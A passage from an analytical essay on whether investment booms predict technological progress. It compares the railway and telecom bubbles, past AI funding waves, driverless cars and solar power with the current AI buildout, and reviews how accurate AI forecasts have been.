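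Campbell and Odlyzko agree that investors failed to look far ahead but disagree about whether they could have. Some causes of the losses were hard to foresee, such as the potato blight of 1845 and the financial crisis of 1847. Odlyzko has the better argument about the overbuilding, which was not hard to foresee because Parliament published what it had approved. But for forecasts of up to three years, Campbell's result is more useful than the usual stories about madness, since it suggests that prices in a boom can be informative about the next two years and badly wrong about the fifth. That information was about dividends, though, and no comparable test exists for AI capability.

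Including dividends, the established railways returned about 7 percent in total from January 1843 to the end of 1850, while the other companies returned 57 percent. An investor who bought at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44 percent by the end of 1850.

These losses didn't fall mainly on amateurs. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used Parliament's lists of people who had promised money to new lines. Women and clergymen, the usual examples of naive investors, supplied 1.2 percent of the capital. Merchants supplied 31 percent, and directors of established railways 15 percent. The directors tended to pick lines that did better than average in the long run. Members of the committees that promoted new lines picked worse ones, although they had inside knowledge of those projects and the same "skin in the game" that Sarma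 and colleagues see in AI investors.

### Fiber and the dot-com crash

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former head of the country's telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found that traffic was only about doubling each year. At UUNET's rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubled annually.

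In 1995 and 1996 internet traffic grew about elevenfold a year, doubling roughly every 105 days. People in the industry kept citing that rate after growth had slowed. METR's 3.6-month doubling time for AI time horizons is almost the same and also comes from a short period. METR publishes its measurements, whereas nobody produced data to support the later claims about traffic. Still, the episode is a reason to recheck a fast trend before relying on it for several more years.

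Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, telephone companies and new competitors increased the miles of long-distance fiber-optic cable in the United States about fivefold to carry the expected traffic. Over the same period, better equipment at the ends of the cables multiplied what each fiber could carry by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while total demand grew about fourfold. Demand grew so slowly partly because the internet made up only a tenth of long-distance capacity in 1997. Ordinary phone calls and private company networks used most of the rest, and they were growing much more slowly than internet traffic.

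The fivefold increase in fiber alone would have roughly matched the fourfold increase in demand. Most of the glut came from the hundredfold improvement in equipment, so investors lost money partly because the technology improved faster than they could sell the added capacity. The same could happen with AI chips, as some investors seem to have feared when DeepSeek released R1.

*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* also disputes that companies laid too much cable. Carriers often swapped or leased stretches of each other's networks, so several could count the same route. After separating the miles each company owned from those it shared, the study finds too many swaps and leases but no excessive building. This fits the fivefold figure. But Communications of the ACM reports that companies never connected much of the fiber they laid in the 1990s.

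The telecom crash came in 2000, when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*. Noam (2006) estimates that shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide, in an industry that had built up more than $1 trillion of debt. Capital investment fell by half, and the industry stabilized only in 2004. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that changes in regulation did as much as technology to start the boom, which would make it a less direct precedent for AI.

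Internet companies went through a related boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* takes one explanation for the high prices from research by Ofek and Richardson, which is that investors disagreed widely about internet shares and pessimists found it hard to bet against them. If a tenth of investors think a share is worth $100 and everyone else thinks it is worth $20, the optimists alone can set the price as long as few shares are for sale. The boom produced Amazon, but also two well-known failures, Webvan and Pets.com.

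People kept using the internet through the crash. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic was still roughly doubling every year afterward, and they expected demand to catch up with capacity within a few years if this continued. Traffic growth slowed to around 50 percent a year by the late 2000s. Telecommunications companies' total revenue also kept growing, by 5 to 10 percent a year, but their spending on new equipment collapsed, which ruined the suppliers.

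### What larger samples show

People chose railways and fiber as cases because they ended badly. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch took a better approach in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by comparing dozens of major innovations from about 150 years, including many that never produced a bubble. They point to four conditions that made the difference: great uncertainty about how the technology will make money, companies that specialize in it and sell shares to the public, inexperienced investors, and a story that makes the technology easy to get excited about.

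None of the four conditions is about whether the technology works. AI clearly meets the first and last. It has met the second more fully since Anthropic's stock-market listing let the public buy shares in a leading developer. If Goldfarb and Kirsch are right, these conditions make a bubble more likely no matter how quickly AI improves.

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied steep price rises, whether or not a crash followed. They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices then crashed, falling by 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years. The chance of a crash was about 20 percent after a 50 percent rise relative to the market, and about 80 percent after a 150 percent rise.

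Average returns after the steep rises were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. An investor who sold every industry whose shares had doubled would have avoided the crashes without reliably earning more. The study covers only share prices, so it doesn't measure how often the technology behind a crash went on to succeed.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi show in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that a boom and bust can happen even if all investors are rational and the technology succeeds. When few people use a new technology, its failure would do little harm to the rest of the economy. Investors can offset the risk with their other holdings, so they accept a moderate return. Once the whole economy starts to depend on the technology, its failure would hurt all their holdings at once, so they demand a higher return.

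For example, suppose investors expect each share of a company to pay $8 a year forever and require an annual return of 8 percent. The share is worth $100. Good news raises the expected payment to $12, and the price rises to $150. The technology then spreads so widely that investors require 14 percent. They now expect $13 a year, but the price falls to $93. Shareholders have lost 38 percent since the peak, although the expected payment has risen throughout.

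The theory is hard to apply to the best-known case, Britain's railway mania. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested whether the growing likelihood of large-scale railway adoption could explain share prices during the mania, and found little evidence that it did. The theory is still a good reason not to assume that a fall in AI shares must be bad news about AI.

### How the AI boom compares

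Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) put AI capital spending at 0.8 percent of US GDP in late 2025, compared with peaks of 1.5 percent or more in other technology booms. By its estimate, hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the telecom boom. They are now on course to spend $776–796 billion, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. That percentage somewhat overstates AI's share, because some of the money is spent on things other than AI or outside the US.

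| | British railways, 1840s | Telecoms, late 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment as share of GDP | 7.3% at the peak | About 2.2% at the peak | About 2.5% and rising |
| Life of the main assets | Many decades | Decades for fiber, years for equipment | Years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Source of the money | Individuals buying shares in installments | Shares and heavy borrowing | Mostly company profits, about a third new debt |
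| Who invests | Over 1,000 proposed companies | Telephone companies and many new rivals | Mainly five companies |

AI investment is about the same share of the economy as railway investment was in 1845. It would have to reach about $2.3 trillion a year to match the railway peak of 1847. The hyperscalers' estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027 is less than half of that.

The biggest difference between AI and these earlier bubbles is how long the assets last. Trains still run on lines from the 1840s, and companies could connect unused fiber years after the telecom crash. If an AI chip loses 25 percent of its value each year, less than a third of that value remains after four years. An AI crash would therefore leave users with some cheap computing power for a few years, but not with infrastructure that lasts as long as the railways have.

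AI's financing still looks safer than the telecom boom's, because most hyperscalers have other income to repay lenders. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that a crash does limited damage when banks have stayed out of the boom. That is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because AI debt is growing.

When a few companies do most of the spending, the total depends more on each one's decisions. Amazon accounts for more than a quarter of the five companies' capex in 2026, so if it halved its spending, the total would fall by about 14 percent. No single railway promoter had that much influence on total railway investment. But a few rich companies can survive a bad investment that would bankrupt hundreds of small ones.

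Share prices are some evidence that AI is in a bubble. Goldman Sachs reports that the average AI infrastructure stock it follows returned 44 percent in 2025, up to mid-December, while analysts' forecasts of earnings two years ahead rose only 9 percent. Investors were therefore paying about a third more for each dollar of expected earnings. That could mean they had become too optimistic, or that they expected faster growth after those two years. The railway investors Campbell studied made their worst mistakes about similarly distant years.

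*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. It divides the industry into layers and compares each layer's revenue, competition and funding with the prices investors pay. Chipmakers and cloud companies do best in this comparison because they already earn large sums. Nvidia, for example, took in $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026. The parts that look most like a bubble are highly valued private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centers.

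The paper bases these conclusions on other people's research and company reports. It proposes five kinds of evidence for judging each layer: exposure to AI, fundamental value, price movements, hype, and whether capex pays for itself. It doesn't run the tests, so its verdict is informed judgment. One test looks for explosive price growth, where each rise makes a larger one more likely. The paper acknowledges that this test can't distinguish a bubble from a company whose profits are growing explosively, which is a serious problem when judging a company like Nvidia.

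### What a crash would tell a capability forecaster

Investors in the railway and telecom booms were broadly right that the technology was important and that people would use it, but wrong about how soon demand would arrive and how much of the benefit they could keep. If hyperscalers are making the same mistake, they could lose a lot of money even if AI becomes as capable as they expect. AI kept improving during the autumn 2026 sell-off, which fits that pattern so far.

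A crash can slow a technology down. Noam reports that research and development in telecommunications "withered" after 2000. Internet traffic could keep growing because the cables were already in the ground. AI capability is more exposed to a crash because it depends on continued spending on experiments and training runs. The railway record suggests a slowdown would take time to appear, since most of the track investors had paid for opened after share prices had peaked.

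Railways and the internet also make bubbles look like better evidence of a technology's promise than they are, because people remember bubbles around technologies that turned out to matter. Suppose 100 booms have ended in crashes, and the technology worked in 50 of them. If people remember 80 percent of the crashes involving successful technologies and 20 percent of the others, they remember 50 crashes, 40 of which involved a technology that worked. They will conclude that the technology works in 80 percent of bubbles, when the true figure is 50 percent. British promoters in the 1830s also wanted to run trains with sails and rockets, but people rarely cite those schemes as precedents for AI. Driverless cars and the expert systems of the 1980s attracted large sums long before they could do what investors hoped.

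People also tend to remember the booms that ended in disaster. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the British railway boom of the 1830s, which was wildly speculative and cost the equivalent of about $2 trillion for today's United States, but made money for investors who held on. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another boom that is almost forgotten, although it added about as much track as the famous one of the 1840s and its investors did badly.

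The railway boom of the 1830s was the main precedent investors had in 1845. Share prices had crashed in 1837 and later recovered as the new lines became profitable. When prices fell again after 1845, many investors assumed they would recover again and kept paying their installments.

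## When money came before the technology worked, and when it came after

AI investors have often funded machines that nobody yet knew how to build, unlike the railway investors of the 1840s, who funded trains that already ran. Some of the biggest advances in AI also came when few people were funding it. How well funding predicts capability therefore depends on whether the money or the working technology came first. The dates of past funding and technical milestones give some idea of when to expect each order.

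### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's rules of thumb. To build one, engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote the answers as if-then rules, tested them on sample cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the field, thought a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

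Investors could point to a real success at the computer maker DEC, which used a system called XCON to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. XCON grew from 480 rules to about 2,500 by 1984, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings DEC reported. But few companies had a problem worth $40 million a year, and many found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones. The systems also became unreliable outside their narrow subject and couldn't learn. Senator adds that they often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnoses illnesses saves a doctor little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things.

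At a conference in 1984, when money was pouring into AI, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years in which the startups failed, self-driving vehicles didn't work and funding dried up. He called it unlikely, but most of it had happened by the end of the decade.

Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, began much the same way, with bold ideas, university prototypes and startups. They became standard business software and made Oracle one of the world's largest companies. In 1983, an outsider could hardly have told from the funding which of the two technologies would last.

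The $500 million figure that Sarma and colleagues give for the Cyc knowledge base comes from the same history of the boom. That figure probably covers the whole research consortium that housed Cyc. If so, Cyc itself cost much less, and the gap between AI spending then and now is even wider.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

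The planners set numerical targets, which makes the project unusually easy to judge. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* lists them. The translation system was to have a 100,000-word vocabulary, get 90 percent of a text right and cost at most 30 percent as much as a human translator. The speech system was to recognize 10,000 words, a Go program was to play like a good amateur, and the hardware was to carry out 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. In 1984 Gaines thought several of these goals, including the one for speech, were "not very demanding" given what researchers could already do.

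The engineers met the hardware target. Their first machine, in 1983, was designed for 30,000 inferences a second. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* found that the final machines managed about 100 million, more than 3,000 times as many, though the unit of measurement may have changed somewhat. Progress had looked slower in 1989, when the Los Angeles Times reported that the machine had 64 processors instead of the 1,000 first announced.

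The applications mostly didn't follow. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, had hoped to see "actual use" of the technology by the end and found little. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", although he considered that an unfair measure of basic research. A New York Times story from June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, blamed a change in the computer industry, saying that the project's technical path had seemed sensible in 1982 but manufacturers had taken a different one ten years later. Go programs reached the level of a good amateur only around 2010, by playing out huge numbers of random games, and good machine translation came from statistics and neural networks. Neither relied on the project's logical rules.

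The money bought what engineers already knew how to scale up. More processors gave more inferences per second, but it was only an assumption that faster inference would lead to translation and speech. A forecaster who checked only the hardware would have reported in 1992 that the project had succeeded.

### Driverless cars

DARPA, the US military's research agency, also paid for a self-driving land vehicle in the 1980s and gave up on it at the end of 1987. The next large wave of money was private, and companies set target dates for their driverless cars. In December 2015 Elon Musk said that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. In 2016 Ford promised a ride service for 2021 using cars without steering wheels. General Motors (GM) planned to start one in large cities in 2019. In 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars to its fleet and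 that they could provide about a million trips a day. Production for the service was due to start in 2020. By 2022 the industry had raised about $100 billion, according to the consultancy McKinsey.

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. GM's subsidiary Cruise got further and carried paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

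Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so on the narrowest reading the optimists were roughly on time. They were much less accurate about scale. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and service in 15 American cities by October. The weekly figure works out to about 57,000 rides a day, or 6 percent of the million a day Waymo had talked about in 2018. The fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo wants to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo would then have the fleet it announced in 2018, about five years late.

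Whether the service can pay for itself is still uncertain. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted a record 1.5 million Waymo rides in September, but that the cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo outlasted Argo largely because Alphabet could afford such losses for longer.

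Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn, mainly to add cars and cities. By then it had been running cars without drivers for more than five years. In 2018, investors in the company were betting on whether the technology would work at all. A chart of driverless-car funding would show the 2018 and 2026 money as the same kind of investment.

### Neural networks before 2012

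A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. In the 1980s mainstream AI researchers largely dismissed the idea. A leading 1983 textbook, quoted in Communications of the ACM, said of attempts to learn from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success." Interest in AI as a whole then collapsed. In 2010 English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, and the rate was still falling.

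Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The network's five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it for five or six days on two consumer graphics cards, which sold new for about $500 each.

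Dedicated funding had been small before the result. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported a small group around Hinton since 2004, on a budget of well under a million dollars a year. Large sums came right after the result. In March 2013 Google bought the three researchers' new company, which had no products, for a reported $44 million.

Anyone tracking AI funding in 2011 would have missed the revival of neural networks, partly because it went by another name. The researchers behind it mostly called their work machine learning, according to a later column in Communications of the ACM.

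The breakthrough also cost more than $1,000 if one counts what others had already paid. Video game players had financed two decades of improvements in graphics chips. Internet users had uploaded the photographs, and the contest's organizers had paid tens of thousands of online workers to label them. Money for AI was scarce, but a forecaster could have tracked the more plentiful spending on computing power and data.

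### Language models from 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, took about a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which the thousand H100 chips in the earlier example could now complete in under three weeks. Stanford's AI Index estimates that the computing power cost about $4.3 million. Salaries and failed experiments added to that, but the total was still tiny compared with what Argo or Cruise was spending at the time.

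Each investment followed one result and paid for the next. The largest increase came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. Spending on data centers rose even later. The five hyperscalers' capex fell slightly in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and rose sharply only in 2024. A forecaster relying on capex would have seen no sign of the fastest improvement in language software up to that time.

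Many researchers were late too. Senator finds that at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences, the number of papers with titles mentioning large language models rose from one in 2022 and two in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The count exaggerates the delay, since reviewing takes months and specialists in language publish elsewhere, but it suggests that investors weren't unusually slow.

### Solar power after the clean-energy bust

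Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean-energy startups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). More than 90 percent of the startups that raised their first large round after 2007 returned less than investors had put in. Yearly funding fell from over $5 billion in 2008 to about $2 billion in 2013, and the number of new companies fell from 75 in 2007 to 24.

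Solar power got cheaper throughout. The International Renewable Energy Agency finds that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2023.

The venture investors had mostly backed other ways of making panels. Nanosolar, Solyndra and Miasole used a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, which was expected to be light, flexible and cheap to process. They never matched the scale of ordinary silicon panel makers, who could borrow well-tested methods from the chip industry. Gaddy and colleagues found that startups working on new materials and processes, for solar and other uses, returned a sixth of what investors put in, while energy software startups returned about three and a half times the investment.

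Solar power still had other sources of money when its venture funding collapsed. Germany and other countries subsidized panels, and Chinese banks lent to the factories that made them. Both sums were far larger than what venture firms had invested, but venture funding was the part that Silicon Valley watched most closely. A forecaster in 2012 could have concluded from the collapse that solar technology had failed, when cheap solar panels were one of the reasons for it.

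### The six cases side by side

| Case | Money | What people promised, and by when | What happened, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | About $1 billion a year in 1985 | Professional-level decisions, within a few years | Useful narrow tools from about 1980; industry collapsed around 1990 |
| Fifth Generation | $417 million, 1982–1992 | Fast inference, translation, speech and amateur-level Go, in about ten years | Inference speed by 1992; Go around 2010 and good translation in the 2010s, by other methods |
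| Driverless cars | About $100 billion by 2022 | City ride services by 2019–2021 | Small public service in 2020; 15 cities and about 4,000 cars in 2026 |
| Neural networks | Under $1 million a year from their main dedicated backer; about $1,000 for graphics cards | No dated promise | Won ImageNet in 2012 |
| Language models | About $4.3 million to train GPT-3; $1 billion for OpenAI from Microsoft in 2019 | No dated promise | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 |
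| Solar power | $25 billion of venture money for all clean energy, 2006–2011 | Cheap energy from new technologies, with a payoff in three to five years | New materials mostly failed; electricity from silicon panels 90% cheaper by 2023 |

In the first three cases, the people raising money could describe the finished product, such as a driverless car, and what it would earn long before anyone knew how to make it. The neural-network researchers had no product to describe, but their approach took little money to test, so they had results before they had investors. This difference is probably the most common reason money comes early or late, and it has little to do with how close the technology is to working.

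### What separates the cases

Language models improved by a measured amount for each increase in spending, which is the clearest difference between them and driverless cars. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found that the error a language model makes when it predicts text falls steadily as training compute rises. With L for the error and C for the compute:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of 11 percent. Some of these trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. The formula doesn't predict what a model with 11 percent less error can do, but OpenAI could use it to predict, before anyone paid for a larger model, that such a model would be better. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

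Solar panels had a similar curve. Their price had fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. World solar capacity grew about 35-fold between 2010 and 2023, which is roughly five doublings, so on that curve prices would fall by about two thirds (0.8^5 is about 0.33), and they fell even more. Driverless-car companies had no such curve in 2017. They published how many miles their cars drove and how often a human had to take over, but the roads, the weather and the rules for taking over differed so much that nobody could calculate what another billion dollars would achieve.

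The Fifth Generation project shows why it matters what the curve measures. Funding increased the project's inference speed, but that was the wrong quantity to track.

Users also tolerate some failures much more easily than others. Suppose an AI charges $5 to attempt a programming task, succeeds half the time, and each attempt costs $20 to test. Each success then costs $50 on average, compared with the $500 a programmer might charge. The AI would break even with a success rate of only 5 percent. Now suppose a robotaxi completes 9,999 out of 10,000 rides safely and causes $1 million of harm on the other. The average harm is $100 a ride, several times a typical fare. The car would have to become about a hundred times safer to reduce that to $1.

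Rare failures are also slow to measure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cars exactly that dangerous would have a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, so a company's cars would have to drive at least that far without one. Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles only in October 2026 (Fraga 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Companies can shorten the wait by spending more to put more cars on the road, but few cities will allow thousands of them before a company has shown that they are safe. OpenAI could release GPT-3 while it still made things up constantly, because its mistakes wasted only a little of most users' time.

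A clearly defined milestone matters less than one might expect. The Fifth Generation project had the best-defined targets of the six cases and missed most of them, while language models had no agreed target. A clear milestone does let a forecaster find out early that a forecast is going wrong. Musk's two-year forecast could be checked in December 2017, whereas buyers of "expert-level" software could be disappointed for years before anyone agreed that it had failed.

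### Software, office work and robots today

Programming and mathematics do well on all three counts. The time horizon has grown steadily for years, and in the tests by Whitfill and colleagues it rose predictably with training compute. Tests catch many wrong programs and a proof checker catches wrong proofs, so a model that often fails is still useful. The milestones are clear, since a conjecture is either proved or not. Spending is reasonably good evidence about the next few years in these areas, although most of the information comes from the measured curve, and spending mainly shows how far along that curve developers can afford to go.

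AI research itself is close behind. A failed experiment wastes computing time but hurts nobody. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when AI has automated the work, though, because the evidence is inside a few companies and consists partly of their managers' opinions.

Much less of this holds for office work that depends on judgment. Someone has to read the result to judge whether it is good, as METR's staff did with the tests that models designed, and that can take as long as doing the work. Expert systems failed partly for this reason, and partly because they did only a piece of each job. Today's models learn from text and don't need 59 people to write their rules, so they avoid the worst of the upkeep. But they may still do only the easy tenth of a profession's work. Large investment here is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do the whole job.

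In medicine and law, the acceptable number of mistakes depends on the task. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion before acting on it can tolerate a fair number. A system that prescribes drugs on its own has little room for error, as with a robotaxi, so forecasters should expect similar delays.

Robotics looks most like driverless cars. A household robot that drops one glass in a hundred is only a nuisance, but dropping a child even once in a million tries would be a disaster. Training data is also scarce because robots have to collect much of it in real time, while language models started with most of the internet. METR estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software was doubling about every 20 months, compared with every seven months or less for programming tasks. Investors have still funded robotics companies such as Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, which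 raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. As with Ford's driverless cars in 2016, it is easy to say what a robot that does housework would be worth.

Progress in robotics could speed up if larger models improve robots as predictably as they improved chatbots. Several companies are betting on that, but a published curve showing this improvement would be much better evidence than their funding. Robots should also reach factories and warehouses before homes, because a company can keep people out of their way. Even then, deployment will depend on how fast the machines can be built. Waymo needs 16,000 more cars to expand, whereas a developer can offer a better language model to a hundred million people as soon as it has the chips to run it.

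In software, a forecaster can combine funding data with a measured trend to estimate what AI will do in 2028. In robotics, I expect the trend in failure rates to be a better guide than funding, and I would add several years to any date in a fundraising announcement.

### How far six cases can go

Six cases are too few to establish a rule. If coin tosses decided which cases had a trait, there would be a one in 64 chance that all the successes had it and all the failures lacked it. Someone who checked 20 such traits would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that fit (1 − (63/64)^20). The three tests here are more plausible than coin tosses, but they come from people who already knew how the cases had ended.

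People also choose examples of neglected research in hindsight, as they do examples of bubbles. Neural networks are a famous example because they eventually worked. Case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to an earlier one, dominated the AAAI conference in 1990 and never had a comparable breakthrough. Histories rarely mention the many other ideas that had little funding and never attracted more. A method's lack of funding is therefore no sign that it is about to succeed.

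The selection also makes early money look worse than it is. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and a plan to read human DNA within 15 years, when the available methods were still far too slow and expensive to do it. It finished in 2003, two years early. Its scientists could measure how many letters they had read and what each one cost, and an error in the sequence harmed nobody while they corrected it.

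## How accurate surveys, forecasters and prediction markets have been on AI

Forecasters can predict AI progress without investment data by extending a trend in test scores, surveying researchers or looking up the odds on a prediction market. Enough of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened to show what mistakes people make. Investment data is worth adding only if it would have corrected some of those mistakes.

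### How forecasts are scored

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. It should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

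The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25.

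Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If every event on a list has a 70 percent chance, the best possible forecaster will average 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Comparisons are therefore fair only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Forecasters often give a range when the answer is a number. A calibrated forecaster's 80 percent ranges contain the true answer four times in five.

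### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people for four months in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts, and 89 were experts on AI or other subjects. They discussed the questions in teams and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

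The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers' own review.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
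| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results were independent, the full set would have been about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

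Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology.

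The sample of AI experts was also tiny. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that only five of them answered one of the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, and only nine answered another.

Two mechanical methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the extended trend. Many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such methods. Still, a test of whether capital flows improve forecasts should compare forecasts that use them with an extended trend, because beating the average expert is too easy.

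In 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts that put the best score on the MATH benchmark at 12.7 percent in mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2023, made a year earlier, was much closer. The best score was 69.6 percent, near the middle of his predicted range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well. Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts below both, its superforecasters below the experts, and the paid forecasters on another site, Hypermind, last. His ranking covers only two benchmarks and includes his own forecasts.

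Steinhardt's reasoning is more informative than the ranking. Steinhardt correctly predicted that most of the improvement on MMLU would come from scaling up general-purpose models, but forgot, for MATH, that developers would also train larger models on more data. Larger models and more data both require more compute, so someone who followed developers' training plans would have had relevant information that the test scores didn't contain.

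### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 on their forecasts of AI progress for the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for a human expert's solution. Scores on the other benchmarks are the percentage of tasks solved.

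| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

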